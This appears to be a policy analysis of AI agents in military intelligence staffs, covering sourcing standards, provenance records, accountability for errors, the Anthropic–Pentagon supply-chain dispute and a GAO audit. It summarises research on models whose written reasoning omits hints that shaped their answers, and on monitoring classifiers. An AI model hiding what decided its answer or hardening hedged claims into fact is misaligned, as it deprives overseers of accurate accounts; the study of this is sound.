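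Recipients should also know when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example through a watermark, unless operational or security reasons prevent this. Disclosure would help AI agents as well as human readers, because it could stop an agent from mistaking another model's summary for a new report.

The directive doesn't specify what "to the maximum extent practicable" requires. A developer might regard a list of the forty documents as all that is practicable, while an analyst might want a link from every sentence.

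Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, a supplement to Directive 206, introduced more specific rules on citing AI in December 2024. It covers publicly and commercially available information and the intelligence analysts produce from it. An earlier edition from 2017 was not public, according to Federal News Network, and a Pangea Research guide for open-source analysts notes that it didn't mention AI. The new edition requires enough detail for a reader to evaluate what an AI tool contributed. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists the tool's name, the model version, relevant settings, performance figures and the origin of the training data.

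ODNI's Chris Rasmussen told GovCIO Media & Research, in *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, that analysts could cite AI answers and judgments and "how they were determined". The standard's example of a description for generative AI is less detailed than that. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post from a software supplier, reproduces the example, which names an invented platform and gives a prompt asking for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns what the analyst requested, but not which articles the model used or whether it used any.

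Pangea Research explains that the standard treats AI tools as sources. This makes sense for a model that identifies ships in a photograph, since its label is new information with a measurable error rate. It works less well for a summary. The orchestrator hasn't observed the battery, so citing it would point the reader to a text processor instead of the source that saw the battery. A summary needs two entries, one for the original report and one for the model that shortened it. It is also unclear whether the rules on citing AI apply to a model that summarises only secret reports, because they belong to a standard on open sources.

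Practice is moving faster than these rules. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported in April that the CIA had used AI to write an intelligence report without human involvement. Deputy director Michael Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, Ellis also said that analysts were experimenting with ways to evaluate and cite insights from AI. The article's open questions include how to source such analysis and how much confidence to attach to it.

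### Citations, explanations, logs and written reasoning

Developers may offer any of four things when a customer asks for traceability, and each allows a different check.

A citation lets an officer check whether the source supports the claim. But it doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim, since a model can write a sentence first and then find a reference that fits.

An explanation gives reasons, such as an empty launch site and heavy vehicles on the coast road at night, to accept a claim. Officers can judge it by its evidence and logic, as they would a colleague's argument. It can be a good argument even if the model reached its answer another way.

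The program around the model saves a log of the steps in a run, called the trajectory. This log is the best evidence of what happened because it doesn't depend on the model's own account. However, it shows only that a report was in the prompt, not that the report affected the answer.

Written reasoning is the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer. A model generates this text in the same way as any other, and the text can leave out whatever decided the answer. People easily mistake it for a transcript of how the model reached its conclusion.

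*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the port case, the orchestrator might rank the sea route highest because the officer's request implied that the commander liked it, and then write a page about fuel and distance without mentioning the commander's preference.

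The result is limited because both models are old and the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models had to work through a hint in writing to use it, their reasoning almost always revealed that they had used it. Written reasoning is therefore worth keeping because it may expose a mistake, but a factor may have played a part even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The experiment in which edited reasoning misled model judges is another reason to grade what an agent did separately from what it wrote about it.

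To find out whether a report influenced a judgment, the staff can run the task repeatedly with and without the report. If the summary places the battery inland in 28 of 30 runs with the report and in 3 of 30 without it, the judgment almost certainly depends on that report. If the figure hardly changes, either the report didn't matter or another document contains the same information. Testing one report this way takes 60 runs, so a headquarters would reserve it for the few judgments that could change the commander's choice.

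### How well models handle sources and doubt

No public test seems to measure how well current models meet Directives 203 and 206 on real intelligence reports. MA-Bench comes closest, with briefs that presented a moderately confident attribution as confirmed fact. That mistake violates the standard on uncertainty, and readers can't see it unless they open the source.

Most evidence on citations comes from journalism. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of answers. These were consumer products searching the open web. A newer model working from forty known documents has an easier task and should do better, but the study shows why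 a headquarters should count only the references that support their claims.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines something closer to the battery problem. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. A typical case is changing "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". Model summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such generalisations. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse.

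The texts were scientific and suppliers have since replaced most of the models, so the rates may be very different for a 2026 model that reads intelligence. But any short summary could plausibly lose qualifications in the same way, because they take up space and a sentence usually reads better without them. Instructing a model to "be accurate" evidently does not reliably prevent this.

Accuracy scores alone can also hide how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 52 per cent. A test that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.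 Testers of intelligence summaries should include plenty of questions that the documents don't answer, and give credit for "unknown" on those questions.

### One witness behind several reports

Three of the forty reports mention that the battery has left the headland, and all three trace back to the same dock worker. A liaison officer at the port heard the story from the dock worker, a neighbouring command's daily digest copied the liaison officer's report, and a commercial service that monitors social media found a post by the dock worker. A summary written without tracing the reports might reasonably describe the move as "confirmed by multiple sources".

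A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the staff starts with a 25 per cent chance that the battery has moved, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that a report like this is three times as likely to arrive if the battery has moved as if it hasn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

new odds = old odds × 3.

| Independent reports | Odds | Probability | Term in Directive 203 |
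| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | Likely |
| 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% | Very likely |

If all three reports rest on the dock worker, only the first line applies. Treating them as independent raises the probability from 50 to 90 per cent without any new evidence.

Human analysts have long faced this problem, and Directive 206 encourages them to summarise which sources are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". The supplement on open sources adds a rule for commercial data. Pangea Research explains that if a provider didn't create the data, the citation should identify who did, where the data is hosted and what the provider changed.

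Agents can create the problem themselves. If the orchestrator saves its summary in the document store, another agent may retrieve it the next day and count it as one more report. Two agents may also agree only because they read the same summary. To prevent this, software can trace each claim back to its origins and count those instead of the reports. If the digest names its source, the software will trace it to the dock worker. It can't find a connection that nobody recorded, so when a source's origin is unknown, the software should say so in the summary and not count the source as independent confirmation.

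### When "may have moved" becomes "has moved"

The liaison officer wrote that the battery "may have moved". The word "may" isn't in the directive's table, and raw reports often contain such words because the person on the spot can't give a probability. The orchestrator shortens each report to a one-line note, then merges the notes into its summary. As a result, the supply agent receives the move as a fact and plans a sea route close to the headland.

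A provenance record would show where the wording changed:

| Entry and time | Source or agent | What happened | Wording | Certainty | Rests on | Used by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, 04:10 | Liaison officer | Wrote the report | "The battery may have moved inland." | Possible, one second-hand account | Dock worker | B |
| B, 06:02 | Orchestrator | Shortened A to one line | "Battery reported to have moved inland." | Missing | A | C |
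| C, 06:09 | Orchestrator | Merged B with other notes | "The battery has moved inland." | Fact | B | D |
| D, 06:31 | Supply agent | Planned the sea route | "Ships pass 8 km off the headland." | Depends on C | C | Third course of action |

When the commander asks why the route passes so close to the battery, an officer can follow the entries from D to A in a minute or two and find that the route relies on a dock worker having told someone the battery might have gone. The commander may still choose that route, but would probably want a drone to look at the headland first.

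An ordinary citation would have made the change harder to notice. The summary cites a genuine report about the battery, so an officer who checks only that the subject matches will accept it. The columns for certainty and dependence draw attention to the one word that matters. The staff can also use the last column to find plans that need correcting if the report turns out to be wrong.

The program around the model should record the times, the agent's identity and the documents in the prompt, since it has this information directly. The model has to propose which passage supports each sentence, and may get this wrong. Software can verify that the passage exists and was in the prompt. A person or another model then has to judge whether the passage supports the sentence.

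The headquarters can also adopt a rule that no step may raise the certainty of a claim without adding evidence. The software would stop at entry B because its certainty is missing, and at entry C because it restates a possibility as fact. If new evidence justifies a firmer statement, the record must name that evidence. When a course of action depends on a claim, it would be safest to keep the claim's original wording in every summary.

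Lost caveats add up from step to step, as errors do in a long run. If each of two summaries drops a tenth of the caveats it receives, seven or eight out of forty disappear. To measure the actual rate, testers can put 200 hedged statements through the workflow and have officers compare the original wording with the final wording. The workflow might pass if no more than two statements come out firmer and neither affects a course of action. Testers should also count statements that come out weaker, because an orchestrator could otherwise pass the test by adding "possibly" to every statement.

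### Secrecy and storage

Some readers of the plan should not know who the dock worker is. Directive 206 already lets analysts leave out parts of a reference that are more highly classified than the document itself, as long as someone with the right clearance can still find the source. A provenance record can work the same way. The supply officer would see an identifier and "one second-hand account, unconfirmed", while an intelligence officer could open the full entry.

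The caveat may disappear along with the source's name. ODNI encourages agencies to produce versions of their analysis at lower levels of classification so that more people can use them, and *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) sets rules for doing so. Somebody preparing such a version might delete "according to one unconfirmed source" because it reveals that a source exists, leaving a sentence that looks like a fact. The program should therefore store the certainty of a claim separately from the source's identity and include that certainty in every version.

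AI also makes it harder to decide how secret an output is. Under Directive 505, agencies must judge whether a system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output gets the highest classification and tightest restrictions of any of that data, unless established guidance justifies a different marking. One top-secret report among the forty could then make an ordinary load plan top secret, and the people who load the ships couldn't read it. The staff could run a separate agent for the most secret material and have an officer decide what to pass on. The loaders could then read the plan, but the officer may hold back a detail that would have changed it.

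Storage is fairly cheap by comparison. Suppose a run makes 200 calls to a model, with an average prompt of 50,000 tokens at about four bytes each. Saving every prompt takes 40 megabytes. At 400 runs a day, the headquarters needs about 16 gigabytes a day, or 6 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard disk. Drone video and database snapshots would take much more space, but the record can often point to a copy that another office already keeps.

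People's time is the bigger constraint. At one minute per call, reading the log of a single run would take over three hours, so nobody will read many logs. Officers need to start from a claim and see only the entries that support it. The full log must stay available in case those entries are wrong or incomplete, and for investigators who later need to establish who made a mistake.

Spies would also want a complete log, because it holds forty reports, the draft plans and the staff's doubts in one place. Deleting it quickly would reduce that risk, but Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources, including chat transcripts, for at least a year. If a product's judgments have a stated period of validity, agencies keep the sources for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. A headquarters could follow the same rule for its agents' logs, encrypt them, and record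 everyone who opens one.

In a crisis or an urgent military operation, the directive lets analysts issue a product without full references and supply them within 30 days. This is a sensible allowance for a human analyst at 03:00, but agents don't need it, because software can attach the references while they work. The port operation lasts only 96 hours, so references supplied under this exception could arrive weeks after the ships have passed the headland, but the commander should have them before choosing the route.

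## Who answers for an error

A provenance record can show where a wrong figure came from, but not who should have stopped it. Liivoja describes the principles on military AI as non-binding guidance, so each armed force has to decide for itself who has which duties.

Suppose the port staff has adopted the expiry rule for individual facts. The connection to the fuel office keeps failing and fuel figures keep expiring, so the fuel officer raises the figures' default lifetime from 24 hours to 30 days. As in the earlier example, the fuel office issues its estimate on day 1 and withdraws it on day 3. This time the withdrawal notice gives the port's name but not the estimate's reference number, so the software doesn't link the notice to the estimate.

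On day 17 the agents use the old figure to plan an airlift. Two days later, six transport aircraft land 150 soldiers at the port and can't refuel. The soldiers' vehicles need the same fuel, so the unit spends 31 hours on an open airfield within range of the missile battery, though nobody dies.

Several people and two companies had a part in the error. The programme office buys and manages the system, and the integrator is the company that connects the language model to data and tools.

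| Role | Duty | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Disclose the model's known weaknesses | Warned that the model sometimes uses saved notes instead of searching |
| Integrator | Connect the model as the contract specifies | Matched withdrawal notices to figures by reference number, as specified |
| Programme office | Write the requirements | Left out matching by place name, which would have caused false alarms |
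| Tester | Report what the tests covered and what they left out | Tested 300 withdrawals, all with reference numbers, and reported this |
| Fielding authority (the chief of staff) | Decide whether and how the staff may use the system | Read the test report and approved 60 days of use |
| Staff officers | Keep the data current and check the plan | Changed the default lifetime; opened the reference and found a genuine estimate |
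| Commander | Weigh the risks and choose | Asked about the battery but not about the fuel |

All of these decisions are defensible, and most headquarters would probably make some of them.

### What "responsible" can mean

Everyone in the table helped to cause the stranding, since a different decision by almost any of them could have prevented it. The language model was also a cause, because it generated the figure from its training instead of searching for it. Causation is a poor guide to who should answer for the stranding, because the causes include software that can't be held to account and a tester who did the job properly.

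A duty is a task that someone has before anything goes wrong. The tester had a duty to report the gap in the tests and did. The fuel officer was allowed to extend a single figure by up to 24 hours, but the rule didn't specify who could change the default for all figures. Nobody was responsible for that decision, so the officer made it without breaking a rule.

A person is answerable if they owe an explanation to someone entitled to demand it, whether or not they are at fault. The chief of staff has to explain the approval to the commander even if it was sensible.

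Legal liability means a court can order someone to pay or punish them, and it covers less than many people expect. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Feres v. United States* (1950), American soldiers generally can't sue the government for injuries connected with their service. They might sue a supplier, but under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the supplier can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

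This may do little to protect the developer of a general-purpose model, since nobody wrote a precise specification for how the model should treat old fuel figures. But the condition about warnings gives every supplier a good reason to disclose weaknesses.

Command responsibility has two meanings. By military custom, commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do, including leaving soldiers stranded on an airfield. In international criminal law, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The legal doctrine doesn't cover the stranded unit, because nobody committed a crime. An AI agent also doesn't count as a subordinate under the doctrine, but a commander could be liable if officers knowingly attacked a hospital that an agent had listed as a target and the commander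 ignored the reports.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that no assignment of duties can fully solve the problem. Andreas Matthias set out the argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), mostly with civilian machines in mind. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can justly answer for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
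2. When a machine learns its own behaviour, nobody foresees or controls the particular output.
3. So nobody can justly answer for the harm that the output causes.

The premise about foresight and control matches how people normally assign blame. Few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed without warning just after a proper service. The premise about learning machines is based on how developers build them. A programmer who writes every rule can in principle work out what the program will do, but a trained network's behaviour comes from its data, and its operator supplies only a goal.

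Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added that waging war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who can't predict a machine built to choose for itself and may have warned the army about the risk. It would also be unfair to blame a commander who didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

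The argument is weaker when AI gives advice. An autonomous weapon can hit a target before anyone learns what it has chosen, but a load plan has no effect until officers approve it. The officers didn't control which fuel figure the model wrote, but they decided whether aircraft took off based on it, and they could have called the fuel office first.

This answer works only if the officers had a fair chance of finding the mistake. The planning officer who checked the reference found that the estimate existed and contained the right number. Punishing that officer would create what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.

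The premise about foresight also fails to distinguish foreseeing a particular error from foreseeing errors of that kind. A haulage company knows that some of its tyres will burst, though not which ones, and it has to carry spares. If tests find an outdated figure in one plan in a hundred, the chief of staff should expect outdated figures in some plans once the workflow is in use.

People can therefore answer for fielding a system with a known error rate, and for relying on it without a second source. Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted that commanders take on the risk that an ordinary weapon will go astray, but he thought it became less fair to hold them responsible as the machine made more of the choice itself. His objection has some force for weapons, but much less for a load plan, because a person still has to accept the plan.

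Some errors will be ones that no reasonable test would have found, and Matthias is probably right that nobody deserves blame for them. But a headquarters can still give someone the duty to stop the system, find the cause, explain it to the soldiers and put things right, because none of these duties depends on having foreseen the error.

### Many small decisions

The stranding is also a case of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

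Suppose seven people each accept a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious error. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99⁷, or nearly 7 per cent. Nobody approved that combined risk, and the commander might have refused it.

Extra checks help less than they seem to if checkers rely on one another. Five independent checks that each catch 90 per cent of errors let through one error in 100,000. If each checker takes less care because four others are also checking, and so catches only half of the errors, one in 32 gets through.

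Even after everyone has given the inquiry a reasonable account of their own part, someone must still answer for how the parts fitted together. The fielding authority is the best candidate, because that official sees the test report, knows how the staff will use the system and can refuse to approve it. The approval should therefore include an estimate of the total risk as well as a list of passed tests. The headquarters also owes the soldiers an explanation and a remedy, even if no individual deserves punishment. It has to name the person who will deliver them, because otherwise everyone can easily assume that someone else is responsible.

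### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Model developers are furthest from military operations, and what they can answer for depends on how much control they keep over their models. A dispute over that control between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, reached two federal courts in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon had asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining limits but kept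 two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its services without the limits.

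Emil Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation and had sought an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

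The worry about the telephone call is reasonable, because a headquarters can't wait for a company's lawyer to answer when a launcher is about to fire. But a limit known in advance is different from a veto during an operation, because a staff can plan around it, as it plans around a truck's maximum load, by using another model for the prohibited task. Limits cause more trouble when their meaning is unclear. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier's reserved control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

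On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The difference in their wording has decided the litigation so far:

| Law | Who or what it covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 3252, a military procurement law | An "adversary" who may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August |
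| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | "Any person" who may sabotage, maliciously alter "or otherwise manipulate" a product | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September, by two votes to one |

Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority attributed the exclusion to failed contract talks and held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive. On that reading, the government could even designate a software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that any contractor that enforces lawful limits in good faith could become a "risk".

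The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and no decision seems to be public yet.

Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been thinking of earlier terms or the commercial terms.

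### What the other suppliers accepted

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. The department described the purpose as "lawful operational use", and Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose", according to *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters report carried by Hiru News.

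NSPM-11 has since made such terms hard to avoid. According to War on the Rocks, the June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that limit what the department can do with their technology.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but still claims to have red lines. CDO Magazine (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement excludes domestic surveillance of Americans and using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the company provides its models only through the cloud and runs the safety software around them, including classifiers that it says will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

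That is OpenAI's own account. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published, but he runs a competitor that had just lost its government business. The arrangement would be easier to judge if OpenAI or the Pentagon disclosed what happens when a classifier flags a request. If the software can block the request, OpenAI could have more technical influence over a running operation than Anthropic had. If it just records the request, OpenAI can only complain afterwards.

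### What a supplier can promise, see or refuse

A supplier can make promises about the model it delivers, including its version, its known weaknesses and the tasks its developers trained it to refuse. It can't promise that a load plan will be right, because it doesn't control the fuel data, the integrator's software or the officers' checks.

On classified networks the supplier may also see very little. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic can't read the department's prompts to Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and that its usage limits were "purely contractual". The system gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see those either. A supplier with so little access can't have a duty to notice that an agent is using old fuel figures. Greater access would let it notice more but also expose military plans to more people.

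A company can refuse by declining a contract, training its model not to do certain tasks, or cutting off access if it runs the servers. The California court found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a deployed model. To change one, it had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested and approved before use.

The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and on updates it could in theory supply. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also worried that trained restrictions might cause a defence system to "fail to engage".

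Trained refusals are a risk with any supplier's models. A headquarters can look for them before deployment by testing the model on sensitive subjects such as missile batteries and casualties. Testing won't find every refusal, but neither would switching suppliers. The developer should also have to list the restrictions it knows about, and contracts could require this. The Vanguard USA reports that the Pentagon's October templates on politically neutral AI similarly require information about models.

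After the September ruling, Michael wrote that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". If the department alone decides how to use a model, it should answer for those uses. It can still hold a supplier to account for hiding a defect, but not for failing to prevent a use the supplier couldn't see or refuse. The department therefore needs its own people to test the models. War on the Rocks points out that NSPM-11 didn't identify an office to do this or direct any money to it.

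### A table of duties

For the fuel figure, the port headquarters could assign each duty to a named person, with a deputy, and list them on a roster. The roster would keep old entries because officers change posts.

| Step | Owner | Record to keep | What the owner can suspend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue and withdraw fuel estimates | Duty officer at the fuel office | Reference number, time and reason | The estimate |
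| Set how long figures stay valid | Fuel officer, with the chief of staff's signature for any new default | Old and new settings, and the reason | Use of any fuel figure |
| Supply the model | Developer's safety contact | Version, known weaknesses and trained restrictions | Delivery of new versions |
| Connect the model to data | Integrator's lead engineer | Every change to the software, and notices it couldn't match | The connection |
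| Write and update requirements | Programme manager | Each requirement, and each request turned down | Installation of new versions |
| Test the workflow | Test leader | Cases covered and cases left out | Certification of the test results |
| Approve its use | Chief of staff | Signed decision, total risk accepted and expiry date | The whole workflow |
| Check a plan | Planning officer on duty | Facts confirmed outside the system | That plan |
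| Choose a course of action | Commander | The choice and the doubts the commander knew about | The operation |

The watch officer can still halt all the agents at once. Anyone else who suspects a problem can ask the watch officer to halt them and shouldn't need proof. Restarting should be harder than stopping, so only the chief of staff can approve a restart, after reading an account of what went wrong.

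With these records, an investigator could find out in an hour or two who raised the lifetime to 30 days and who approved it, and could see that the withdrawal notice was in the integrator's list of unmatched notices. The chief of staff would have to explain why the new default seemed safe, and the lead engineer would have to explain what happened to the list. The table might also have prevented the stranding, because a second person would have had to sign for the change. But a busy chief of staff can sign without thinking, just as a reviewer can approve a target list without reading it.

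Too many owners would recreate the problem of many hands, so the chief of staff also answers for the gaps between the steps, including any decision the table doesn't assign.

### Reporting the incident

The planning officer on duty files the first report within an hour of learning that the aircraft can't refuel. It needs only the time, the plan's number, the harm so far and whether anyone has suspended the workflow. Within a day the chief of staff adds the software versions, the saved trajectory, the figure's provenance and a list of other plans that use the same estimate. The list is urgent because another unit may be about to take off on one of those plans.

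Near misses should be reported in the same system as errors that cause harm. If an officer happens to telephone the fuel office and catches the mistake, no soldier is stranded, but the software still has the same fault. A headquarters that reports only harm would not learn about the fault until it caused an accident.

People report fewer errors if a report can end their career. The US Air Force addresses this by separating its confidential safety investigations of serious aircraft accidents from its legal investigations. The port headquarters could do the same and promise not to use an officer's prompt report of their own honest mistake as grounds for punishment. The promise shouldn't cover deliberate violations or altered logs.

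The headquarters also has to share the report outside its own staff. Other staffs that use the same workflow should receive it within a day, since their software has the same fault. The integrator needs enough detail to fix how withdrawal notices are matched. The developer can't see the classified prompts, so an officer has to write a version of the report that omits the port, the unit and the route. The developer could try to reproduce the error from a sentence such as "The model used a 16-day-old saved figure without searching for a newer one."

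The developer should also warn the headquarters about errors that other customers find. If a civilian customer discovers that the model tends to use its saved notes instead of running a new search, the headquarters should hear of it from the developer before its next airlift. A Senate bill deals with incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Until the law requires such warnings, the programme office can write the duty into the contract, with a deadline and the name of the officer who must receive them.

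## What makes a standard binding

How far a rule binds people depends on who must comply, who checks, who can waive it, and what happens after a breach. For example, a programme office can withhold money from a supplier that misses a reporting deadline in its contract, but the office's own staff may face no consequences for missing the same deadline if it was set in a memo.

The table answers these four questions for five kinds of document, with an example of each. The answers describe what usually happens.

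| Document | Who must comply | Who checks | Who can waive it | What follows from a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memo (the six tenets of 2021) | Pentagon offices and project teams | Mostly the same offices | The department's leaders | Criticism, if anyone notices |
| Department instruction (the software rules of September 2026) | Every team that develops software for the department | Code reviewers and security officials | The department's leaders | The code stays out of the product |
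| Contract clause (the "unbiased AI" terms of October 2026) | The supplier | The contracting officer, with reports from users | The contracting officer, within the rules on purchasing | A written notice, then possibly loss of the contract |
| Statute (the defence act for 2026) | The secretary of defense | Committees of Congress and their auditors | Congress, or an official whom the act names | Hearings, withheld funds, occasionally a lawsuit |
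| International declaration (the Political Declaration of 2023) | Nobody legally; the endorsing states politically | Other states, informally | Each state for itself | Embarrassment |

A document's form is only a rough guide to how binding it is. The 2021 tenets and Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 are both memos, but in the strategy the secretary gives orders to named officials, while the tenets mostly describe priorities. A project manager could reasonably treat the strategy as an order and the tenets as advice.

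A statute ranks above the Pentagon's own rules, but the remedies for violating it are slow. The Pentagon pays no fine if it misses a deadline Congress has set, and an ordinary citizen usually can't sue to enforce the deadline. A contracting officer can act much sooner by refusing to pay an invoice.

The forms also bind different people. Suppose the port headquarters wants to make its halt requirement binding. A contract can oblige the integrator to deliver software that closes the gateway within 10 seconds, and to repair it without charge if one of the 300 trials fails. It can't oblige a watch officer to be at the desk, so the headquarters also needs a standing order. Only Congress can prevent a later secretary from waiving the requirement to save time.

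### The October 2026 audit

On 14 October 2026, GAO published its review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked for it in a report on a defence bill. Committee reports aren't law, but GAO normally carries out the reviews that committees request.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the five military services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. An official from each answered questions about one AI project, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI.

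| Answer or finding | Out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| Had taken at least one step on governance | 10 |
| Had set up an oversight body, or begun to | 9 |
| Expected continuous monitoring once the system was in use | 7 |
| Didn't know whether there would be monitoring | 3 |
| Had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| Had requirements that were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |

News reports differ on the last row. KJZZ reports that four officials told GAO their requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that none of the requirements matched the tenets. In both accounts, the officials were describing documents, not how well the systems work. A target detector can be accurate even if nobody has written down how accurate it must be, but its testers then have no agreed figure to test against.

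The three officials who didn't know about monitoring may have been working on systems years from use, since Czyz said some projects were at an early stage. But developers should plan monitoring early, because if they don't build in a log from the start, nobody can later compare the system's behaviour in service with its behaviour in the tests.

The four officials who had identified no operational risks may be a bigger concern than the six who had. This may again be partly because the projects were at an early stage, but a team that examines an AI system closely will nearly always find something that could go wrong.

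These answers can't be generalized to the whole department, as GAO warned. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought there were probably more, so the survey covered less than 3 per cent of them. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent. The officials also had a reason to be generous, because they were describing their own projects.

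The survey covered AI of every kind and closed almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it doesn't cover the people who have since built their own agents there. The count of 378 doesn't capture them either, because GenAI.mil alone has far more agents than that. The department presumably counts a whole platform as one project or a few.

GAO's findings about the central office are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while their parent organisation, the CDAO, was restructuring. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to share their experience, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, Military Times reports. The council's members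 were meant to apply that guidance.

Officials from four of the surveyed organisations told GAO that collaboration could have eased problems they ran into during the gap. Bot Mutiny describes other obstacles from the survey responses. The Marine Corps reported that the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency. Both obstacles would affect a planning staff directly, since much of its work is classified and its agents probably run on a commercial model.

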